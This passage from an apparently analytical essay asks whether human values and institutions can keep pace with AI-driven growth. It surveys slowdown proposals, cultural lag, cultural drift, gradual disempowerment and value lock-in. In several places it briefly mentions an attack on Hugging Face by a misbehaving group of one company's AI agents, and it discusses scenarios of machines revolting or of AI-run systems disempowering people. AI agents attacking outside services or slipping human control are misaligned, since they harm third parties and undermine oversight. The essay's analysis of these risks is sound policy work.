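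Slow adoption gives legislators more time than the task-length figures suggest, at least where harm comes from everyday use. A law on AI in hiring, for example, has to suit the systems employers have actually bought. But slow adoption doesn't help with harms that a single user can cause, such as the attack on Hugging Face by one company's agents. Adoption may also speed up suddenly, since a company that hires AI workers needn't redesign as many jobs around them.

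### Preparing before the change

If institutions can't move quickly, they could start sooner. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the 2025 paper cited earlier for its estimates of robot growth. They argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that AI's cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

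Institutions would not speed up as much as technology. If technology advanced ten times faster, the 80 months between the proposal of Europe's AI Act and the start of its main duties would contain 67 years' worth of technological change at the ordinary pace. A fifty-year lag, like the one Ogburn measured, would have to shrink to five years just to leave people no further behind.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could leave many of these problems to future advanced AI systems, which would be better at solving them. But they argue that other problems will arise before such systems exist, or will be settled early in a way that is hard to undo. Their examples include who controls the most powerful systems, what rights digital minds should have and who may claim resources in space. They recommend starting now on safeguards against a small group seizing power, and on AI tools that improve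 public decisions.

The AI Act gives this argument mixed support. Europe began early, so it had a draft to amend when ChatGPT appeared. But the drafters had not foreseen the kind of AI that mattered most 19 months later. Detailed rules for a machine-run economy, written ten years ahead, would probably fare worse, since no such economy exists to base them on.

Preparation seems more promising when people can predict what will change, even if they can't predict when. A parliament could decide in advance that if wages fall below a certain share of national income, a tax on capital will rise to fund a basic income for everyone. Legislators could debate the rule for years, and it could still take effect within a month once triggered. Values are harder to prepare, because people seldom adopt a new idea of what they owe each other before they feel a need for it.

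### Slowing the technology

The remaining remedy is to slow the change itself. In 1922 Ogburn thought this was hardly possible, though President Hoover's committee later recommended it for some changes. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to ask for a slowdown. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

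In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole AI industry to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misbehaving group of agents could do. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits with government support, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea within hours.

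Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability, mainly for safety research but also for public debate. That could be a lot of time for research, but values that change over generations would shift very little, since people with an adjustment time of thirty years close only about 6 per cent of a gap in two years.

A slower economy would help institutions keep up more than it would help values. In the earlier model, an institution with an adjustment time of five years would be 7.5 steps behind after eight monthly doublings of output but only 4.0 behind after eight yearly ones. For values with an adjustment time of thirty years, the same slowdown would make little difference. Amodei's plan would slow the development of AI models rather than the economy, and output could still double quickly if companies used existing models to run factories.

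Some critics object that AI companies are the ones calling for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that developers would save the cost of training better models and lose few sales, because most business customers don't use the newest ones. If she is right, a slowdown would do little to delay the spread of AI through the economy, but it would give firms time to catch up with existing models.

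Others fear that a country that slows down will lose its lead to one that doesn't. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They would have less to follow if the United States slowed down. The article concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. This only partly answers the objection, because the estimate depends on how much Chinese companies learn from American ones.

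At the end of November, Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considered a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026), the law would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had meanwhile adopted its own experimental 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January.

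Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to go much further and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that anyone could enforce them as written. He adds that AI companies have let in outside evaluators but haven't given them the full access they were promised.

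In early December 2026, pacing still depended on proposals and voluntary commitments. A compulsory 90-day wait might slow AI noticeably. If a company would otherwise produce a new model every six months, and could do no useful work on the next one during the wait, the interval would grow to nine months. AI would then advance at two-thirds of its former speed, and METR's measure of task length would double about every six months instead of every four.

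## Would mismatch become the normal state of things?

Even if a 90-day wait slowed AI by a third, values would still fall far behind an economy that doubled within months. Ogburn thought unfinished adjustments might pile up until people had to make many of them at once. Later writers have suggested other outcomes. Mismatch might become permanent, or values might drift further from what keeps a society going. People might settle on general values, such as toleration, that survive almost any change in how they live. If machines did all the work, people's values might stop mattering to the economy. Or someone might use AI to enforce one set of values permanently.

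### When the world changes faster than people do

The American writer Alvin Toffler gave the best-known account of permanent mismatch in *Future Shock* (1970). He credited Ogburn with showing that strain arises when some parts of society change faster than others, but he thought society as a whole could also change too fast for the people in it. He called the resulting stress and disorientation "future shock". To show how new the problem was, he divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years. He wrote that people spent some 650 of them in caves, and that most of the goods in daily use in 1970 first appeared in the 800th.

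Toffler's best evidence came from medicine. Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had scored common upheavals, giving 100 points to the death of a husband or wife and 50 to getting married. Rahe then found that sailors with high scores before a voyage fell ill more often during it. But the correlation among about 2,700 sailors was only 0.118, so upheavals accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in illness. The scale also measures events in a person's own life, not the speed of social change, so a medieval farmer who lost his wife and his land in the same year would have scored highly even in a society that hardly changed.

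The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa, in *Social Acceleration* (2005), compared the pace of social change with the pace at which generations replace one another. In early modern Europe, he argues, work and family life changed more slowly than that, so a son could usually take up his father's trade. In the industrial age, they changed at about the same pace as the generations. Young people chose their own occupation and spouse and typically kept both for life. Since about 1970, work and family life in rich countries have changed faster than generations do, and one person may have several occupations and marriages.

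The Rogers model leaves out change within a lifetime, because people in it face new conditions only between generations. In Rosa's account, what people learn at twenty may be useless by forty. He also thinks modern societies can't easily slow down. Firms, welfare systems and governments all rely on growth, so a society has to keep speeding up just to stay as it is.

Judging by Rosa's own examples of jobs and marriages, however, American life has not clearly sped up in recent decades. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the typical employee had been with the same employer for 3.5 years in 1983 and 3.9 years in 2024. The divorce rate has fallen by more than half since about 1980, partly because fewer people marry. An ageing workforce explains some of the steadiness in job tenure, and a job can change a great deal while the worker stays with the same employer.

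Any illness caused by fast change should show most clearly in the fastest-growing countries. In China, the suicide rate fell from about 23 per 100,000 people a year in the late 1990s, among the highest in the world, to about 10 by 2009–11, while the economy more than tripled. One common explanation is that moving to the cities let many young women leave unhappy homes in the countryside. Yet the economist Richard Easterlin and his colleagues found that life satisfaction in China fell during the 1990s and later recovered only partly, although consumption per head rose about fourfold between 1990 and 2010. They attributed the fall to unemployment and the loss of secure state jobs and benefits. Ogburn would have recognised this as a lag, because the old safety net disappeared before a new one had replaced it.

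South Korea's suicide rate more than tripled between the early 1990s and 2011, after the years of fastest growth, and was highest among the old. Many of them had expected their children to support them, just as younger Koreans were giving up the idea that this was the family's job alone. If that contributed to the rise, the harm came from the breakdown of this one arrangement rather than from rapid change in general, and it continued after growth slowed.

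The evidence elsewhere is no clearer. A 2014 review by Amanda Baxter and colleagues found no worldwide rise in rates of anxiety and depression between 1990 and 2010, while world output nearly doubled. Among American teenagers, the share who had suffered a major depressive episode in the previous year rose from about 8 per cent in 2010 to about 20 per cent in 2021, though the economy grew by only about 2 per cent a year. Smartphones and social media spread in those years, but researchers disagree about how much they contributed.

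These figures give little support to the idea that fast growth by itself makes people ill, but they can't rule it out for an AI growth mode, because none of these economies doubled in less than about seven years.

Mismatch could also last a lifetime without being permanent. If a growth mode lasted eight monthly doublings and values had an adjustment time of thirty years, they would still be about 1.5 steps behind fifty years after the mode began. If it lasted 44 monthly doublings, they would be about nine steps behind. The gap would be closing in both cases, but few people who were adults when growth began would live to see it close.

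### Drift without selection

Hanson expects something worse than lag, which he calls cultural drift. Lagging values at least move towards what the economy needs, but he thinks many of today's norms are moving away from anything that would help a society last. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a 2024 interview, he explains that some cultural changes follow a programme that evolution built into people long ago, as when they behave differently in a crowd. Others happen because groups with useful customs outlast groups without them. Drift is every other change. People may like the results, but they have no particular reason to expect a drifting norm to help their society survive.

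Hanson uses companies as a small-scale example, saying that most innovation in an industry comes from good firms replacing bad ones rather than from bad firms improving. Managers can dismiss almost anyone and stand to make a fortune by repairing a failing company's culture. Yet Hanson and Rutt, who has run several companies, guess that only about a third of such attempts succeed. A country's leaders have less power over its culture and less to gain from repairing it.

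Hanson thinks culture stays useful only under four conditions. There must be many different cultures, and bad ones must fail often enough for better ones to replace them. Their surroundings must not change too quickly, and neither must the cultures themselves for reasons of their own. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that all four conditions have become worse over the past three centuries. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* applies the same test to a society of AI systems or emulated brains:

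| Condition | Three centuries ago | Today | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | National cultures merging into one elite world culture | Unclear, since cheap communication reduces variety but groups may manage the change to AI differently |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and disease | Weak, and mainly through birth rates | Strong, if wages fall to subsistence |
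| Change in surroundings | Population doubled about every thousand years | The economy doubles in under twenty years | The economy doubles every few months or faster |
| Internal drift | Slow, because people were reluctant to change | Fast, because people admire campaigners for change | About as fast as now, relative to the pace of everything else |

He blames the Industrial Revolution for much of this. In *Finish The Industrial Revolution, Or Bust* he writes that industry made people's surroundings change faster, mixed their cultures through travel and trade, and made them rich enough to survive bad customs. The argument covers only norms that one person can't easily change alone, such as those about marriage, schooling and status. It doesn't cover technology and business methods, which still face plenty of competition.

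The main remaining selection comes from differences in birth rates, and it is slow. The Amish, a farming people in North America who keep apart from modern life, number about 400,000 and double roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would reach eight billion in a little under 290 years. Hanson uses such projections to suggest that strict religious groups could replace today's liberal societies. But an economy that doubled every month would double nearly 3,500 times in 290 years, so differences in birth rates could not change human values fast enough to keep up with it.

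Hanson has given different answers on whether AI cultures would escape the problem. In his essay on industry, he asks why AI systems with a culture modelled on ours would do any better. In his post on digital minds, he is more hopeful about selection. Factories could copy digital workers faster than the economy grows, which would push wages down to subsistence, and cultures with bad norms would then fail as they did among poor farmers. But selection would work only if the workers could form their own cultures. If people keep tight control over them out of fear, he writes, drift will continue for both humans and machines, perhaps until the machines revolt.

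He was "a bit more optimistic" by the time he wrote *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, because people who object to markets running schools or families may accept markets running the world of AI. He thinks this could fail if people love AI systems enough to shield them from competition, or fear them enough to forbid them from having any culture but ours.

A commenter on the post asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation is to cut humans out. The commenter also accused Hanson of using "adaptive" in several senses. The word could mean that a culture spreads well, that its members have many children, or that an AI system earns profits that pay for more copies of it. Success in one sense doesn't guarantee success in another. For example, capitalism has spread around the world while the people living under it have had fewer children.

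It is also unclear who drift is a problem for. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replaced liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. Hanson replied that people who value their culture have reason to care if it is replaced, just as Romans who loved theirs had reason to resist the rise of Christian culture. He added that the fall of a culture shared by most of the world would do widespread damage. His reply makes the argument easier to accept but less distinctive, because the argument now depends on people valuing what would be lost.

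Much of the evidence is about births. Hanson also lists mental illness, drug addiction, complicated laws and overspending on schools and medicine, but he doesn't show that any of these makes a society less likely to last. His forecast of decline also depends on the claim that a shrinking population stops innovating. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by a blogger who accepts much of his diagnosis, calls this the weakest step in the argument. The claim relies on a model by Charles Jones, who wrote that his results were "not a forecast". The post also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who think universities and research institutes have made innovation less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

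This dispute would hardly matter in an AI growth mode. As Hanson accepts, machines could replace the missing workers and inventors, so low birth rates would no longer threaten the economy. Cultural drift would have to cause some other harm, and he has not identified one as clear as low birth rates.

People can sometimes reason their way to good norms without waiting for bad ones to ruin a society. American states adopted workmen's compensation without another state having to collapse first, because legislators could count injuries and read German law. Rutt, who has worked on computer programs that evolve, compares drift to making random changes to a program without weeding out the bad ones, which soon ruins it. But campaigners propose changes for reasons, sometimes good ones, rather than at random.

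Hanson argues that a thousand unchecked changes probably do harm overall, though he doesn't claim to know that any particular one is bad. His argument is most persuasive for norms whose results take decades to appear, such as those about raising children. In a fast economy a childhood would still last eighteen years, and so much else would change during it that parents could hardly tell what had caused the result.

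### Values general enough to last

Some values may stay the same because they tell people how to deal with change, not how to live. The philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner described a society with such values in *Nations and Nationalism* (1983). He argued that industrial society was the first to depend on continual growth. Growth requires new techniques, which keep altering which jobs exist, so people can't inherit their places in society as peasants did. They need a general education in a shared language so they can retrain and work with strangers. When people keep changing positions, it is also hard to treat some as permanently superior. Gellner thought this mobility led modern people to believe in equality, rather than resulting from that belief.

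On this account, mobility, schooling and rough equality suit a growing economy whatever its level of output, so they would fit before and after a doubling. Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper also favored arrangements that don't depend on knowing which customs the next economy will need. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek argued that since nobody can foresee what people will discover, the law should use general rules to set limits for everyone and leave the rest open. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper wanted institutions that let people test reforms piece by piece and remove bad rulers without violence.

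The Rogers model has a simple equilibrium of this sort, in which practices keep changing forever but the share of people who check for themselves settles at a fixed level. Those people must put effort into checking in every generation, so even this equilibrium would be tiring to live in.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden Congress to restrict speech since 1791, and the economy has doubled about twelve times since then. The amendment's meaning has changed over that time, even though its wording has not. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a ten-year prison sentence for Eugene Debs, a socialist leader, over a speech against World War I. Fifty years later it ruled that the state could punish a speaker for urging crime only if the speech was meant to cause crime at once and was likely to do so. A general value can last through many doublings partly because judges and citizens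 keep changing what it requires, but those changes can also lag behind the economy.

Even so, it would help a great deal if values needed few revisions. Energy use would pass the Sun's total output after 44 doublings. If a general value needed revising once every twenty doublings, it would need only two revisions over that span, while a custom that needed revising at every doubling would need 44.

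General rules also rest on assumptions that hardly anyone notices until they fail. "One person, one vote" works because nobody can create a million voters in an afternoon, but somebody could if courts gave votes to digital minds. Free debate depends on speakers getting tired and listeners being able to hear most of the arguments, which would no longer hold if AI systems did most of the talking. Gellner's own argument has the same weakness, because it ties mobility and mass schooling to an industrial economy's need for workers who can retrain. An economy run by machines would not need such workers, so people would have to maintain equality and education for other reasons.

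Gellner thought growing wealth keeps a society peaceful, because people will put up with a lot if they expect to be better off next year. A society whose values had adapted to perpetual growth might therefore do well while growth lasted but be badly prepared for its end.

### If the economy no longer needs people

Economic pressure on people's values might also disappear. Someone living on dividends from robot factories could do well with almost any values, because the factories would produce as much whether or not their owners rose early, considered work a duty, or saved for old age. The gap between human values and what production requires could then be huge without doing harm.

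Hanson thinks people in rich countries have already moved partly in this direction. In 2009 he called the present a "dream time", because wealth lets people act on false beliefs and impractical values and still live long, happy lives. *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, in First Things, quotes his description of the era as "the most consistently and consequentially deluded and unadaptive of any era ever". His examples include having few children, buying goods because of their advertisements, and paying for medicine that doesn't improve health. He expected the dream time to end when growth slowed, competition returned and most of our descendants again lived close to subsistence. An AI economy could prolong it for people who owned enough assets.

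Their comfort would depend on other people, or machines, continuing to respect their property. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this respect is less secure than it looks. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need them. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. States have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and have often granted rights and schooling in return. If AI did the work, filled the armies and paid the taxes, governments and firms would have less reason to care what people want.

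Culture has had a similar safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, which has limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on among themselves, an ideology could spread without human followers, and that limit would no longer hold. The researchers also expect AI to produce and test ideas much faster than people can learn which ones are dangerous.

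People can lose influence even as they become better off in absolute terms. Suppose people at first receive all the income, and output then doubles every month for a year while their income doubles only once. They end the year twice as rich but with only about 0.05 per cent of total income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more elaborate traditional art than before but have little influence in the states around them.

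Disempowerment is absolute when people can no longer afford what they need because AI-run firms outbid them for land, energy and materials. This could happen quickly, since energy use that doubled every month would take little more than a year to exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

People could avoid much of this by owning the machines, since their income would then grow with output. They would need laws that protect their ownership and a state willing to enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run companies to gain more influence over both as the companies' wealth grows.

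Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence slipping organise, strike, vote and sometimes fight. They also react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear a bank failure withdraw their money and so cause one. Jedlička therefore thinks the greatest disruption could come before advanced AI does, from conflict over its expected arrival. The calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026 fit this view better than the idea of a society that fails to notice.

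Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they doubt that it would be enough. Workers won shorter hours and safer factories partly because employers needed them back at work. Strikes would lose that leverage if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Votes don't lose their force in the same way, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the period when people still have both votes and the leverage to strike. If output doubled every month, that period might last only a year or two once AI could do most jobs, less time than the European Union needed to agree on its AI Act.

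### Values that nobody can change

Values could also stop changing because someone prevents further change. Value lock-in means fixing one set of values for a very long time, for instance through AI systems built to enforce them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI would make this technically possible, because an institution run by AGI could store a detailed description of almost any goals without loss and would probably keep pursuing them for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

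Part of their case rests on ordinary engineering. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a text, and each character in each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong by the next check. If the computer goes by the majority, a mistake requires two copies to be wrong in the same place, which has about a three in a million chance of happening. With five copies, the chance of a mistake is about one in a hundred million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which is why an institution would keep them far apart.

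Preserving a text is easier than preserving its meaning. Scriptures and constitutions have survived for centuries while their readers changed how they interpreted them. Finnveden and colleagues examine how foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that favour other values, and rebellion have brought down lasting regimes. AI could weaken each of these threats. A program does not age, so the same AI could interpret a text for ever. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that rulers with loyal automated armies and civil services would need far fewer human supporters. A world government would have no foreign rivals, so its constitution might last as long as its machines kept working.

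Lock-in can happen without a dictator. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how officials might build the values of their time into systems that allocate money and services, which would then outlast the moral views behind them. This prediction isn't based on measurements, but banks and tax offices already find it hard to replace old software that everything else depends on.

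In the model where the gap grows with each doubling, lock-in stops people from closing it. If a regime fixed its values after eight monthly doublings, the gap of nearly eight steps would remain indefinitely instead of shrinking over the following decades. A regime that waited until people had caught up could preserve values that fit, but it would also preserve any mistake it had missed.

A powerful regime could also change conditions to suit its values. If it guaranteed a comfortable life to everyone who agreed with it and impoverished everyone who didn't, its values would fit those conditions in the narrow sense that people who held them did well, though the values might still be cruel.

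Nobody has shown that lock-in would work in practice. Karnofsky, who thought this century might be the most important in history partly because of lock-in, conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". The longer analysis by Finnveden and colleagues covers whether lock-in is feasible, not how likely it is. Their plan requires AI systems that reliably keep the goals their makers chose, and the attack on Hugging Face is a reminder that developers can't yet guarantee this. Rival states would also have strong reasons to stop anyone close to succeeding. But they would have to stop every attempt, because a single successful lock-in could last.

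### One, ten and fifty years on

Most of these writers gave no dates. The table shows what each view implies if output begins to double every month and growth stops within ten years.

| View | After one year | After ten years | After fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent mismatch (Toffler, Rosa) | Skills and expectations go out of date within months, and distress rises | Young and old alike live by outdated habits, and institutions that relied on growth are in crisis | Values are still behind but catching up, unless growth has resumed |
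| Cultural drift (Hanson) | Human norms have hardly changed, and wealth hides the harm they do | AI cultures compete and improve, if people allow it | Human norms have drifted further, and groups like the Amish have grown more than fivefold |
| Stable general values (Gellner, Hayek, Popper) | Governments rewrite the rules on work and income under existing constitutions | Many customs are new, but toleration and equal treatment still have wide support | The same general values survive, with new meanings |
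| Decoupling (the dream time, prolonged) | Many people stop working but keep their incomes | People live by very different values, and few suffer for it | Little has changed for those who still own property |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | People are richer, but their share of income has collapsed | Governments and firms pay little attention to voters and customers | People can't regain control, and some can't afford land or energy |
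| Lock-in (Finnveden and colleagues) | One group gains control of the most capable AI systems | AI systems enforce its values, which no longer change | The same values remain, whether or not they fit |

After one year it would be hard to tell a prolonged dream time from gradual disempowerment, because people would be richer and work less in both. People's share of total income would be a better guide than average income, and so would whether voters could still make a government adopt a policy that the owners of the machines opposed.
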